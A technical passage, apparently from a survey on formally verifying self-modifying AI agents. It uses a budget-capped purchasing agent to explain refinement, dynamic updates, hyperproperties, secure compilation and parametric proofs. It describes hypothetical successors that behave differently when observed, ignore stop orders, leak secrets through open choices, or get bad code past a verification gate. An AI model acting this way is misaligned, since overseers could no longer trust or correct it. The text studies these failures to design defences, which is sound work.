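1. If c ≤ r, then c ≤ 100 − s, so s + c ≤ 100 and both routines pay c. Afterwards, the new variables add up to (r − c) + (s + c) = r + s = 100.
2. If c > r, then s + c > 100. Both routines pay nothing and change neither variable, so the sum is still 100.

The starting values also have to match. The old agent starts with s = 0, so the new one must start with r = 100. The cap s ≤ 100 becomes r ≥ 0. In the earlier example, the agent had spent 70, bought something for 25 and then refused a purchase of 10. Under Pay′, r goes from 30 to 5, and the routine rejects the purchase of 10 because it is more than 5.

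This kind of argument is a forward simulation, which Morgan and colleagues call downward simulation. Their general rule also covers routines with open choices. With ∃s for "there is some s such that", it reads:

(∃s: r + s = 100 ∧ wp(Pay, R)) ⇒ wp(Pay′, ∃s: r + s = 100 ∧ R)

R may be any outcome that doesn't mention r. If the current value of r matches an old state from which Pay would achieve R, then Pay′ must finish in a state that matches some old state where R is true.

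A proposer who chooses the linking condition could try to cheat by picking one that no pair of states satisfies, such as 0 = 1. Every comparison of linked states then succeeds because there are none to compare. Morgan and colleagues point out that the new program then has no possible starting state, so nobody can implement it. The check on starting values is therefore as important as the check on the routines.

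*Retrenching the Purse*, by Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, describes the Mondex electronic purse, a payment system, as an outstanding industrial example of refinement. Its verification was the first to reach E6, the highest level of the European security scheme ITSEC.

### Carrying the old state into the new program

The proof for Pay′ assumes that the new agent starts from the beginning. A self-modifying agent usually replaces its routine partway through a run, when it has already spent money. Suppose it has spent 70 and installs Pay′ with its normal starting value, r = 100. It can then spend another 100, for a total of 170. Both routines are correct and one refines the other, but the switch lets the agent exceed the cap.

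Engineers face the same problem in dynamic software updating, which means changing a program while it runs. Operators use it to apply security fixes to the Linux kernel without a restart, for example. An update has to include a state transformer as well as the new program. The transformer converts the data of the running program into the form that the new program expects. For the purchasing agent, the right transformer is r := 100 − s. It must establish the linking condition from every state in which the update might happen, and the assignment rule confirms that it does:

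wp(r := 100 − s, r + s = 100) = ((100 − s) + s = 100) = true

With 70 spent, the transformer sets r to 30.

The timing of the update matters too. Suppose the old routine sends the money before adding c to s. The agent has spent 70 and has just sent another 25 when the update arrives. The transformer reads s = 70 and sets r to 30, so the agent can spend 125 in total. The designers can either permit updates only between purchases or write a transformer that accounts for unfinished purchases.

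Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, turn this into a task for ordinary verification tools. They merge the old program, the new program and the transformer into one program. Wherever an update is permitted, the merged program can either continue with the old code or run the transformer and switch to the new code. They prove that the merged program can violate an assertion exactly when the program being updated can, so checking the merged program covers every permitted update time.

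In one test, an update changed a program from storing a collection with duplicates to storing a set without them. The researchers wrote a transformer to remove the duplicates and accidentally introduced a memory error, which the verification tool Thor found. Thor could also prove that the transformer kept every element, but not that it left only one copy of each. Checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version. Redis, a widely used database with about 12,000 lines of code, was too large for Thor, so the researchers had to use a less complete method. These were the limits of tools in 2012, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's AI-assisted proof of a whole kernel suggests that such proofs are now much more practical.

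Sometimes the program's own data isn't enough to decide whether an update is safe. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes a login service that issues tokens and later verifies them. The new version uses stronger encryption and can't verify old tokens. If the update happens after a client has received a token but before the server has checked it, the system gets stuck. Each version of the service has only one internal state, so there is only one way to map old states to new ones, and whether it works depends on the client. An and colleagues use a monitor that watches recent events and permits the update only when no token is outstanding. A purchasing agent could have similar commitments outside its own memory, such as an order that a seller has accepted but not yet charged for, and a linking condition that covers only s and r would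 miss them.

### What a refinement rule lets through

Suppose the gate admits a new payment routine only if it comes with a correct state transformer and a proof that the routine refines Spec. The successor may be faster, store its data differently, or settle choices that Spec left open, but it must not pay beyond the cap or pay without recording the amount.

Some bad successors also pass, because Spec always allows the routine to refuse a purchase. A routine that never pays anything is therefore a valid refinement. The designers can prevent this by requiring payment of every affordable purchase. Spec would then determine the result in every case within the cap, so successors could change only the speed and the internal workings. As a compromise, the designers could require payment of affordable purchases up to 20 and let the successor decide on larger ones. In general, each added guarantee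 protects users from a worse successor but also rules out some successors they might have preferred.

Spec doesn't cover the case where s is already above 100. If a fault sets s to 110, a successor could empty the bank account and still satisfy Spec. Amin's conservative extensions have the same weakness. Replacing the precondition s ≤ 100 with true fixes this, because the routine must then also refuse to pay when s is above 100, as the original routine already does.

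A successor can also be slower. Morgan and colleagues exclude time and memory limits from the properties that refinement preserves, so a routine that takes a year to make each payment still refines Pay. Designers who care about deadlines have to include time in the specification. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan 2009) treats this as a general feature of refinement, which preserves only the kinds of property chosen in advance. Secrecy, for instance, needs a different refinement order, because settling a choice that the specification leaves open can reveal a secret.

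It also matters whether the gate compares a new routine with Spec or with the current routine. Suppose one successor refuses all purchases above 50, as Spec allows. A later successor that pays 60 for an affordable item also refines Spec, but it doesn't refine its predecessor, which guaranteed refusal above 50. If the gate compares each routine with the last one, every choice becomes permanent, and once a routine gives a definite result in every state, all its successors have to give the same results. Comparing each routine with Spec protects the cap equally well and lets the agent reverse a poor choice.

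### Changing the specification on purpose

Much useful self-improvement changes what a program is supposed to do. Hayden and colleagues trace a similar disagreement in research on software updating. Kramer and Magee proposed that an update is correct if it preserves all of the old program's observable behaviour. Bloom and Day replied that this would rule out fixing bugs and adding features. Gupta and colleagues suggested a looser test: the updated program must eventually reach a state the new program could have reached.

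Hayden and colleagues show that this test also fails. Their example is a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from each host. If the update keeps existing connections open and a host is over the limit, the server may never reach a state that the new version could have reached, so the test rejects a reasonable update. But it accepts an update that cuts off every user. They conclude that programmers should state the specific properties they want an update to preserve.

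Another response is to relax refinement. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007) describe retrenchment, a looser relation for pairs of models that refinement can't connect. A retrenchment step can include exceptions, which *Retrenchment* (1999) says may contradict properties of the earlier model. Retrenchment is useful for recording how a design changed, but it can't guarantee value preservation, because an exception might violate the spending cap.

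A better reply to the objection is that only the part of the specification that expresses the values has to stay fixed. Let V be that part and let Kₙ be the task requirements for version n. The postcondition for version n is V ∧ Kₙ. Strengthening a postcondition is always a refinement, so for every successor Tₙ:

w : [pre, V] ⊑ w : [pre, V ∧ Kₙ] ⊑ Tₙ

Kₙ₊₁ need not be related to Kₙ here. The agent might switch from buying the cheapest paper to buying recycled paper, which would break an old task requirement, and the cap would still hold.

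Several recent systems follow this plan. *SEVerA* (2026) builds self-evolving agents that must satisfy a formal specification on all inputs but can improve on a separate measure of usefulness. It wraps each call to a generative model in a contract that every returned output satisfies, whatever the model's parameters are. *Specification is Law* (2022) applies the idea to smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A trusted service stores each smart contract's specification at creation and checks every later upgrade against it.

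*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a system stays within its contract through any finite sequence of contract-preserving changes, such as swapping a model or creating a subagent. The paper calls this result "assumption plumbing" because someone still has to show that each kind of change preserves the contract.

The fixed part can conflict with a new task. If V limits spending to 100 and the new task is to buy a printer for 150, no program can satisfy both. Morgan and colleagues call a specification like this a miracle. Formally, it refines every program, but nobody can implement it, so the designers have to drop the task or change V.

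V may also need rewording when the interface changes. If the agent starts paying in euros as well as dollars, s ≤ 100 no longer has an obvious meaning. Hayden and colleagues handle a simpler case, in which a database adds an argument to its commands. They match each old command to the new version with a default value for the added argument. With two currencies, someone would have to choose an exchange rate, and a rate that undervalued the euro would loosen the cap.

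When the requirements do change, the switch to the new system needs its own rules. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a hospital. A new regulation bars doctors from prescribing medicine when test results have arrived but nobody has examined them. The old workflow didn't record whether results had arrived. If the update moves each patient to the most similar state in the new workflow, the system records that no results have arrived, and a doctor could prescribe without looking at results that have. A safer update records that results may have arrived and requires someone to check.

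They define an update as correct if the old requirements hold until a signal ends them, the new requirements hold from the signal that starts them, a separate transition rule holds throughout, and both signals eventually occur once the update begins. An earlier paper from the group, *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers* (2016), presents a method for automatically building controllers that guide a running system to a state where it can switch safely, and tests it on seven case studies.

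The definition allows a gap in which neither the old nor the new requirements apply. In the hospital, staff use this gap to examine any results. For a self-modifying agent, the gap would be dangerous unless the transition rule includes V. The transition rule is also needed when V becomes stricter. If the designers lower the spending cap from 100 to 80 after the agent has spent 90, no state transformer can make s ≤ 80 true, because the money has already been spent. The rule might instead forbid all purchases until the next budget period.

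Raising the cap to 150 changes the specification, so it is not a refinement and the old proof can't support it. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) treats a legitimate change of requirements as a new version of the contract, with a history separate from improvements under the old version. *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (2026) takes a similar approach to chip designs. It tests each new contract for the behaviour it should preserve and the behaviour it should add, and a human must approve the contract before automated work on the design begins. Pu and colleagues likewise argue that a self-improving system should change its goals only with human authorisation. If the proposer could change the specification, it could raise the cap first and then submit successors that correctly refine the new version.

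## Alignment properties that refinement can destroy

For programs that always finish, refinement means that the specification already allowed every trace of the successor. The successor may have fewer traces because it has settled some choices the specification left open. Refinement preserves a spending cap because it adds no new traces that could exceed the cap. Other requirements depend on what a system could have done as well as on what it did, so a successor can violate them just by removing traces.

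### Requirements on one trace and on all traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines two kinds of requirement. Let T be the set of all traces that a system can produce. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable trace sets, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H.

Suppose there are only two traces, a and b. A system that can produce only a satisfies the trace property "every trace is a or b" but violates the hyperproperty {{a, b}}, which requires both a and b to be possible.

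Every trace property survives refinement, because T′ ⊆ T and T ⊆ P imply T′ ⊆ P. A hyperproperty survives if it meets this condition:

T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T imply T′ ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed and show that refinement preserves these and no others. If H is not subset-closed, some acceptable system T has an unacceptable subset T′, and a successor with exactly the traces in T′ would pass a refinement check against T.

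This limit applies even to a system that never modifies itself, because an implementation M conforms to an interface I when Tr(M) ⊆ Tr(I), the same inclusion that defines refinement. A hyperproperty proved for the interface carries over to an implementation only if it is subset-closed.

### The refinement paradox

Suppose the purchasing agent works for a customer who may tell it in confidence that an office is about to close. The agent has to buy paper and toner from one seller, and the specification lets it buy them in either sequence. There are four possible traces:

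1. No closure, paper first.
2. No closure, toner first.
3. Closure, paper first.
4. Closure, toner first.

A successor buys paper first if no office is closing and toner first otherwise. It can produce only traces 1 and 4, both of which the specification allowed, so it is a valid refinement. But a seller who knows how the agent works can now tell whether an office is closing by seeing which product the agent buys first.

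The successor violates generalized noninterference (GNI). In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for any two traces t₁ and t₂ of a system, the system must also have a trace t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. If t₁ is trace 1 and t₂ is trace 4, then t₃ must be trace 2, which the original agent can produce and the successor can't.

A successor can remove traces without revealing anything about the secret. For example, a successor that always buys paper first has only traces 1 and 3, and it satisfies GNI. The first successor leaks because the traces it removes depend on the secret.

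A refinement can also reveal part of a secret. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds an arbitrary integer y to a secret number h and publishes the sum. Any sum is compatible with any secret. If a later version limits y to at most 9, someone who sees a sum of 20 can deduce that h is at least 11.

Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, although McIver and Morgan (2003) reply that it isn't a paradox, since refinement was never meant to preserve every property. *Pop-Refinement* (Coglio, 2014) traces the problem to an ambiguity in specifications. A specification that lists several outcomes may mean that the program must be able to produce all of them, or that the programmer may pick any of them. Secrecy often depends on the first meaning, while refinement assumes the second.

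An untrusted proposer could exploit the ambiguity. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) describes "devious" refinements, in which a malicious developer represents one abstract value in several ways and uses the difference to store information. For example, a payment routine could store a remaining budget of 30 as either 30 or 30.0. If the interface treats these as the same number, the routine can use the choice between them to store a secret and act on it later.

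### Sorting alignment requirements

Whether refinement preserves a requirement often depends on how the designers formalise it. The table gives two versions of five plausible requirements.

| Requirement | A version that refinement preserves | A version that refinement can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | In every run, s never exceeds 100 | Average spending over all runs is at most 100 |
| Compliance with a stop order | In every run, the agent eventually halts after a stop order | After a stop order, it is possible that the agent halts |
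| Equal behaviour whether or not observed | Any two runs on the same task contain the same actions | Any actions possible on a task under observation are also possible without it, and vice versa |
| Reports that reveal nothing about a secret | Any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same reports | Any report possible with one secret is possible with every other secret |
| Average error rate | In every run, at most 1% of answers are wrong | Over all runs together, at most 1% of answers are wrong |

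The first version of the stop requirement is a liveness property: it requires something good to happen eventually. It survives the removal of traces, but the proof has to cover infinite runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) notes that forward simulation, the method used to compare Pay with Pay′, does not by itself preserve liveness. A successor could take internal steps forever without doing the next thing its predecessor would have done. The paper adds a condition that forces progress. Designers could also set a deadline for halting, which they probably want anyway.

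Refinement can destroy a guarantee that the agent could stop. Suppose the specification allows the agent, after a stop order, either to halt or to make one more purchase and then choose again. A successor that always chooses another purchase follows this specification but has no trace in which it halts. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar hyperproperty, which requires that some runs terminate but not that all do. Designers who mean that the agent must halt should therefore state that requirement in the interface.

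The requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it is watched has the same structure as secrecy, with the observer's presence as the secret. Suppose the specification lets the agent check each invoice either carefully or hastily. A successor that is careful when watched and hasty otherwise is a valid refinement, although the original agent could act either way in both situations. Designers can rule out this successor with the version of the requirement that refinement preserves, but that version also forbids harmless variation, such as a language model's random choice of words. They could allow this variation by treating the random numbers as part of the input and comparing only runs with the same task and random numbers.

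The other version is weak even before refinement. An agent that cheats in 1% of observed runs and 99% of unobserved runs satisfies it, because the agent can either cheat or not cheat in both situations. A better requirement would compare probabilities, but it would be hard to prove that current agents meet it. *PACE* (2026), which examines language-model agents that use tools, treats probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim that its defence achieves it. According to the paper, a proof would need an adequate model of pairs of runs, and a tool's code may not show how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

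The version of secrecy that refinement preserves is close to observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to anyone who can't see the secrets. According to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), this definition assumes that an attacker can choose any refinement of the system, which would explain why it survives refinement. But it also excludes many harmless systems. Mantel objects in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) that approaches based on determinism forbid common forms of parallel processing and limit how abstract a specification can be. The original purchasing agent also fails the test, because the seller may see either sequence.

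An average over all runs depends on how often the system uses each of its options. Suppose one way of answering questions is wrong 0.5% of the time and another 1.5%. An agent that uses each for half its answers has an error rate of 1%. A successor that uses only the second has an error rate of 1.5%, although it does nothing the original agent couldn't do.

If the specification doesn't say how often to use each method, the agent has no single error rate. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) therefore defines probabilistic requirements in terms of schedulers, which are rules for making the choices a specification leaves open. If the error rate is at most 1% under every scheduler, it remains at most 1% when a successor commits to one scheduler. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) defines a stronger form of refinement based on this idea and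 shows that it preserves hyperproperties, including probabilistic ones.

Several of the requirements that survive can use the same kind of gate as a spending cap. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k traces are always enough to show a violation of a requirement, designers can check it as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. To test equal behaviour, the gate could require a proof of the invariant that two copies of the agent, one observed and one not, have taken the same actions so far when given the same task and random numbers. Tools for comparing runs are also improving. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) extends Alloy, a modelling language that could previously test only one trace at a time, to handle requirements such as GNI.

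### Repairs and their costs

When designers need a requirement like GNI, they have to restrict which refinements the gate accepts.

Mantel does this by reusing the proof that the original system was secure. The proof groups together states that an outside observer can't tell apart. Learning a secret must leave the system in the same group. If a public event is possible in one state of a group, it must be possible in all of them and lead to states that are also indistinguishable. A refinement that removes a public event from only some states in a group violates this requirement.

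The purchasing agent has two such states before its first purchase, one in which it knows about a closure and one in which it doesn't. The leaking successor would remove "toner first" when there is no closure and "paper first" when there is one. Mantel defines two operators that can handle such a request:

- The first makes extra removals until the states in each group match again. Here it removes both events from both states, so the secret is safe but the agent can't buy anything.
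- The second refuses any removal that the request doesn't make throughout the group. Here it refuses both, and the agent stays as it was.

If a successor asks to remove "toner first" from both states, either operator agrees, and the agent always buys paper first.

Mantel proves that the operators remove or refuse no more than necessary when the groups are as small as possible. But a refinement can make smaller groups possible, and the paper leaves open how to find them efficiently. The paper's traces are also finite, so its results do not cover eventual compliance with a stop order.

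In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) builds secrecy into the refinement order. Each state has a visible part v, a hidden part h and a "shadow" H, the set of values h could have given what an observer has seen. A new program may produce the outcome (v, h, H₂) only if the old program could produce some (v, h, H₁) with H₁ ⊆ H₂. Refinement can therefore leave the observer less certain about the secret, but never more.

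Let h be 1 if an office is closing and 0 otherwise. Under the original specification, H is {0, 1} whichever product the agent buys first. Under the leaking successor, H is {0} after paper and {1} after toner. No outcome of the original has an H that small, so the new order rejects the successor. The order accepts a successor that always buys paper first, because H is still {0, 1}.

Morgan shows that keeping the ordinary rules of refinement forces the method to assume an observer who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branch the program takes. Consider a program that copies the secret into v, overwrites v with 0, and then may set v to anything. The ordinary rules allow a programmer to merge the last two steps and replace them with one that leaves v alone, so v ends up holding the secret. To avoid this, the method has to count the original program as a leak, even if nobody could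 have read v before it was overwritten.

The restriction still allows useful programs. Morgan, for example, uses the method to derive Rivest's Oblivious Transfer, a cryptographic protocol. McIver's *The Secret Art of Computer Programming* describes how to mark a block of code as atomic, which hides its intermediate values. Programmers may replace code inside such a block only with an exact equivalent. Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) extends Morgan's solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with several actors and policies.

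Coglio changes what a specification is. In pop-refinement, a specification is a condition that a whole program must meet, and one specification refines another if it implies it:

specₙ₊₁(p) ⇒ specₙ(p) for every program p

The initial condition can include GNI, a memory limit or a maximum running time, and every later specification then implies that requirement. One of Coglio's examples is a program that must give a random public output when its public input is 0. A later step can't replace this output with a copy of the secret, because the resulting program would no longer satisfy GNI.

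All hyperproperties survive this kind of refinement, but someone has to prove each implication. A proposer can't establish GNI just by showing that a successor's traces are a subset of its predecessor's. The designers also have to formalise the programming language's syntax and meaning in a proof tool. This makes the guarantee less abstract, since it applies to programs in that language and the designers have to do new work if a successor uses a different one.

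*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) examines when ordinary refinement is enough to preserve a hyperproperty, written as a formula that begins with "for all traces" (∀) or "there is a trace" (∃). If every quantifier is ∀, the requirement survives, because refinement only removes traces. GNI has the form ∀∃, since it requires a suitable trace t₃ for every pair of traces t₁ and t₂. Removing traces leaves fewer pairs to check but may remove the t₃ that a remaining pair needs. Requirements of this form are guaranteed in general to survive only when the successor is equivalent to the original system.

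This condition prevents successors from settling any open choice, but it lets them store their data differently if every old behaviour corresponds to a new one and the requirement carries over correctly. The behaviours of Pay and Pay′ correspond one to one through r = 100 − s. The requirement may not carry over correctly when a successor adds variables. For example, if a new version keeps a log of customers' messages, a secrecy requirement written for the old variables may not mention the log.

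### Robust preservation and full abstraction

The payment routine has to enforce the cap even when a planner tries to defeat it. Secure compilation deals with a similar problem. A compiler translates a program from a source language into a lower-level target language, where hostile code may be able to do things the source language forbids, such as reading another component's memory.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) defines a component as robustly satisfying a property if the property holds no matter what other code (the context) runs with it. Here the payment routine is the component and the planners are its contexts. A compiler robustly preserves the property if, whenever the original component satisfies it in every source context, the compiled component satisfies it in every target context. The same definition applies when a successor moves the routine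 to a new environment, where planners may have new powers.

For trace properties, this is equivalent to a condition on attacks. Write P for the original component and P′ for the compiled one:

For every target context C′ and every trace t of C′ with P′, there is a source context C that can produce t with P.

Any single attack in the new environment was therefore already possible in the old one. For hyperproperties, one source context C has to reproduce the whole set of traces at once:

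Tr(C′ with P′) = Tr(C with P)

Because the trace sets must be equal, the compiler cannot remove traces, for instance by replacing a nondeterministic scheduler with a fixed one. If the designers only need subset-closed hyperproperties, trace inclusion (⊆) is enough.

The two conditions require different protections. Abate and colleagues describe a compiler that makes a component's private variables readable to hostile code. The compiler preserves every trace property, because a source context could have produced any single trace by guessing the secret correctly. It doesn't preserve noninterference, which compares runs with different secrets, because one context can't guess correctly in both. For the purchasing agent, a planner that can read s but not change it doesn't threaten the cap, though it could expose a customer's secret.

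Full abstraction, an older standard for secure compilation, requires that no source context can tell two programs apart if and only if no target context can tell their compiled versions apart. This doesn't guarantee that compilation preserves a spending cap. Abate and colleagues give an example in which source programs accept only true or false. The compiler represents these as 0 and 1 and makes every compiled program output 42 if the input is 3 or more. A program that always returned 0 can now return 42. The compiler still preserves equivalence because it adds the same behavior to every program. A payment routine compiled this way could handle valid costs correctly and empty the account when a planner submits an invalid one.

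*Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation* (Abate, Busi and Tsampas, 2020) shows that full abstraction can also fail to preserve noninterference. The compiler in its example leaves programs unchanged, but one target context can detect when a private variable changes and report it. Robust preservation of hyperproperties doesn't imply full abstraction either, because a hyperproperty can't specify which context produces which traces. The paper proposes a stricter criterion that implies both full abstraction and robust preservation of hyperproperties.

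Full abstraction also requires the compiler to hide differences in code between equivalent programs. This can mean padding programs to the same size and clearing memory before handing over control. Even after that, an attacker who can measure timing may still see the differences. A spending cap needs none of this hiding, because it has to hold against every planner, including one that has read the payment routine's code.

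## Parametric verification: one proof for every component, size and number of steps

The proof of the spending cap treats the planner as a parameter, without assuming a particular one. Parametric verification means proving a property for every possible choice of such a parameter. A designer may leave open how many copies of an agent exist, which component fills a slot in the agent, or how accurate a learned component is. These parameters need different kinds of proof, which differ in how much of a value they can express.

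### Any number of copies

Suppose several purchasing agents share the budget of 100 and have spent 70. Two of them then run the payment routine at the same moment, each for a purchase of 25. Both find that 70 + 25 ≤ 100, both pay, and the total reaches 120. To prevent this, the designers arrange the agents in a ring and give them a single token. An agent may run the payment routine only while it holds the token, and then passes it to the next agent.

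The designers don't know how many agents a customer will run, so they need a result for every number. Model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a finite system, can handle any single number. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, define the parameterised version of the problem. Every agent runs the same program, the process template P, and φ is a requirement on the whole system. For rings, the question is:

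Does a ring of n copies of P satisfy φ for every n?

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property φ holds for every system size n. Given any computer program, they build for each n a finite system that simulates the program's first n steps and then stops. Let φ be the requirement that the simulated program never halts. Each system is easy to check, but φ holds for all n exactly when the original program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) uses the same idea for fault-tolerant networks, in which n processes are enough to simulate n steps.

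Some kinds of system avoid the problem because they have a cutoff. This is a number c such that, if φ holds in every system with up to c copies, it also holds in every larger one. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, lists the cutoffs that Emerson and Namjoshi proved for token rings. They depend on which agents the requirement mentions:

| Agents mentioned | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | An agent that asks to buy something eventually gets a turn | 2 |
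| An agent and the next one | After its turn, an agent doesn't pay again until the next agent has held the token | 3 |
| Any two agents | Two agents never pay at the same time | 4 |
| An agent, the next one and any other | After an agent's turn, no other agent pays before the next one has held the token | 5 |

A requirement about two agents depends only on the token leaving one and later reaching the other, so it makes no difference whether there is one agent between them or fifty. The proof can therefore replace each stretch of unmentioned agents with a single agent. Two agents in a ring have at most two such stretches between them, so a ring of four agents is enough. If the two are neighbours, there is only one stretch and three agents are enough.

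The designers can therefore check rings of up to four agents and conclude that, in a ring of any size, two agents never pay at once and every agent gets its turn. The cap then follows from the original invariant, because payments happen one at a time and each keeps s ≤ 100, whichever agent makes it.

These cutoffs assume that the token travels in one direction, carries no information, and never stays with one agent forever. They also don't cover requirements that depend on the number of steps, such as a rule that each agent must get a turn within ten steps. Aminof and colleagues extend the result to other arrangements. For a requirement about all choices of k agents, the cutoff is 2k in a ring and k + 1 in a network where any agent can pass the token to any other.

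The 2k rule can fail when a requirement is not about all choices of agents. Suppose designers must choose two agents as auditors so that every agent is watched, and each auditor can watch only itself and its two neighbours. They can do this in a ring of six but not in a ring of seven. The requirement mentions three agents (the two auditors and the agent being watched), so the rule would wrongly give a cutoff of six. Aminof and colleagues use a formula of this kind to correct an earlier paper that had applied the rule too broadly.

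### When no cutoff exists

The general problem is undecidable even if the token carries only one of two values, as *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) also points out. No single cutoff can work for all such systems. This is a drawback of writing the remaining budget on the token, although doing so might seem simpler.

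Undecidability only rules out an automatic method that works for every protocol, so the designers can still prove that their own protocol is safe. Let r be the number on the token. The invariant is that r ≥ 0 and that r plus the agents' total spending equals 100. A purchase of c ≤ r lowers r by c and raises total spending by c, and passing the token changes neither amount. The same induction as for one agent therefore proves the invariant for any number of agents.

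Cutoffs also disappear if agents can choose the direction in which they send and receive the token. Aminof and colleagues show that one agent can then act as the controller of a simple computer and the others as its memory. A ring of n agents can count up to n − 1, so each extra agent lets the ring do something smaller rings can't. If a bad event happens only when the count reaches 1,000, every ring of up to 1,000 agents is safe, but a ring of 1,001 is not.

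Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, show that an algorithm can decide whether a protocol has a cutoff when its processes communicate in pairs. In their paper, a cutoff is a size beyond which all the processes can always finish together. The problem is much easier without a leader, but if one process is a leader with its own program, the running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

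### Copies that rewrite themselves differently

All these results assume that every agent, except perhaps a leader, runs the same template. Self-modification breaks this assumption. If one agent installs a program that never gives up the token, all the others wait forever, even though rings of the original program work at every size. The cutoff argument no longer applies because it replaces a stretch of agents with a single agent, assuming that they all behave alike.

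One solution is to make the template general enough to include every permitted program. Each agent starts by choosing one of these programs. A modification is then an ordinary internal step in which the agent switches to another program. Agents can run different programs while following the same template. Aminof and colleagues' cutoffs allow templates with infinitely many states, so there can be infinitely many permitted programs, although an exhaustive search of the small rings may then never finish.

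The gate still has to check that every new program pays only while it holds the token and eventually passes the token on. Checking each program separately isn't enough, because an agent could hold the token forever by replacing its program each time the current one was about to pass it on. The designers could prevent this by allowing only one modification per turn.

The number of agents also stays fixed during a run in these models, whereas a self-modifying agent might create new ones. The designers can represent new agents by starting with a supply of idle ones that only pass the token on and may become active at any time. A proof for every n then covers every finite supply.

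The ring guarantees coordination. It helps enforce a spending limit, which is a value in the sense that it bounds behaviour, but it does not restrict what the agents buy.

### Any component of a given type

Programming languages use types to restrict what a component can receive and return. In *Types, Abstraction and Parametric Polymorphism* (1983), John Reynolds studied functions that must work the same way for every type of data, a property called parametricity. Philip Wadler's *Theorems for free!* (1989) showed how to derive facts about such a function from its type alone.

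Take a function with this type:

plan : for every type α, List(α) → List(α)

The function receives a list of items and returns a list of items of the same type. It has to work for numbers, names or anything else, so it has no way to examine the items. Wadler's free theorem for this type is:

map(f, plan(xs)) = plan(map(f, xs))

Here map(f, xs) applies the function f to each item in the list xs. The equation means that applying f before or after running plan gives the same result. Reversing a list satisfies the equation. If f doubles numbers, [2, 5, 7] becomes [14, 10, 4] either way. Sorting from smallest to largest does not satisfy it if f negates each number. With the same list, sorting first gives [−2, −5, −7], and sorting afterwards gives [−7, −5, −2]. No function of this type can sort, because sorting requires comparing the items.

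The designers of the purchasing agent can use this to limit the planner. They replace the budget with 100 payment tokens, each worth 1 (these are unrelated to the token in the ring). The planner receives the unspent tokens as items of an unknown type α and returns the ones it wants to spend. The free theorem implies that it can't create a token:

1. Suppose there are n unspent tokens, t₁ to tₙ. Consider the type whose only values are the positions 1 to n, and let f(i) = tᵢ.
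2. By the theorem, plan([t₁, …, tₙ]) = map(f, plan([1, …, n])).
3. When plan runs on positions, it can return only positions from 1 to n, because the type has no other values.
4. Every token in the result is therefore f(i) for some i from 1 to n, so it was in the original list.

The planner also needs a catalogue of products, but this doesn't affect the argument as long as the catalogue contains no tokens. The planner can still return the same token twice, since [t₁] → [t₁, t₁] fits the type. So either the payment routine must cancel each token when it accepts it, or the designers must use a language with linear types, which allow a program to use each value only once. With either protection, total spending can't exceed 100, whatever planner the agent installs.

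The proof holds only if the programming language stops the planner from testing an item's type while running, reading the machine's memory, or inspecting other code. A later section covers this problem. A planner that never finishes also satisfies the type, although it doesn't spend anything. A language model produces text and has no types in this sense, so it needs a typed wrapper. For example, the model could write "spend the third token", and the wrapper would look up the third item in the list. If the list has only two items, the request fails.

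This guarantee concerns what the planner can do, not only the format of its output. But a planner that spends all 100 tokens on confetti still has the right type.

### Any setting of a model's weights

A type can't express a requirement such as "give refunds only to eligible customers." *SEVerA*, from March 2026, handles requirements of this kind by checking each output of a learned model while the agent runs. The system builds an agent in four stages:

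1. Ideation: a language model, the planner, decides which calls to learned models the agent needs. For each call, it writes a contract that the output must satisfy and an ordinary program, the fallback, that always satisfies the contract. A verifier checks the fallback.
2. Search: the planner writes an agent program that uses these calls.
3. Verification: the verifier tries to prove that the program meets the user's overall requirement, relying only on the contracts. If the proof fails, the planner tries again.
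4. Learning: training adjusts the weights of the learned models to improve performance.

When the agent makes one of these calls, it tests the model's output against the contract. If the output fails, the agent prompts the model again with the conditions that the output violated. In the experiments, the agent uses the fallback after five failures. For the purchasing agent, the contract might be 0 ≤ c ≤ 100 − s, with a fallback that proposes a purchase of 0.

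The proof that every call satisfies its contract has two cases. If the result came from the model, it passed the test. If it came from the fallback, the verifier has already proved that it satisfies the contract. Neither case depends on the model's weights θ, so the proof holds for all θ, and training can change the weights without requiring a new proof.

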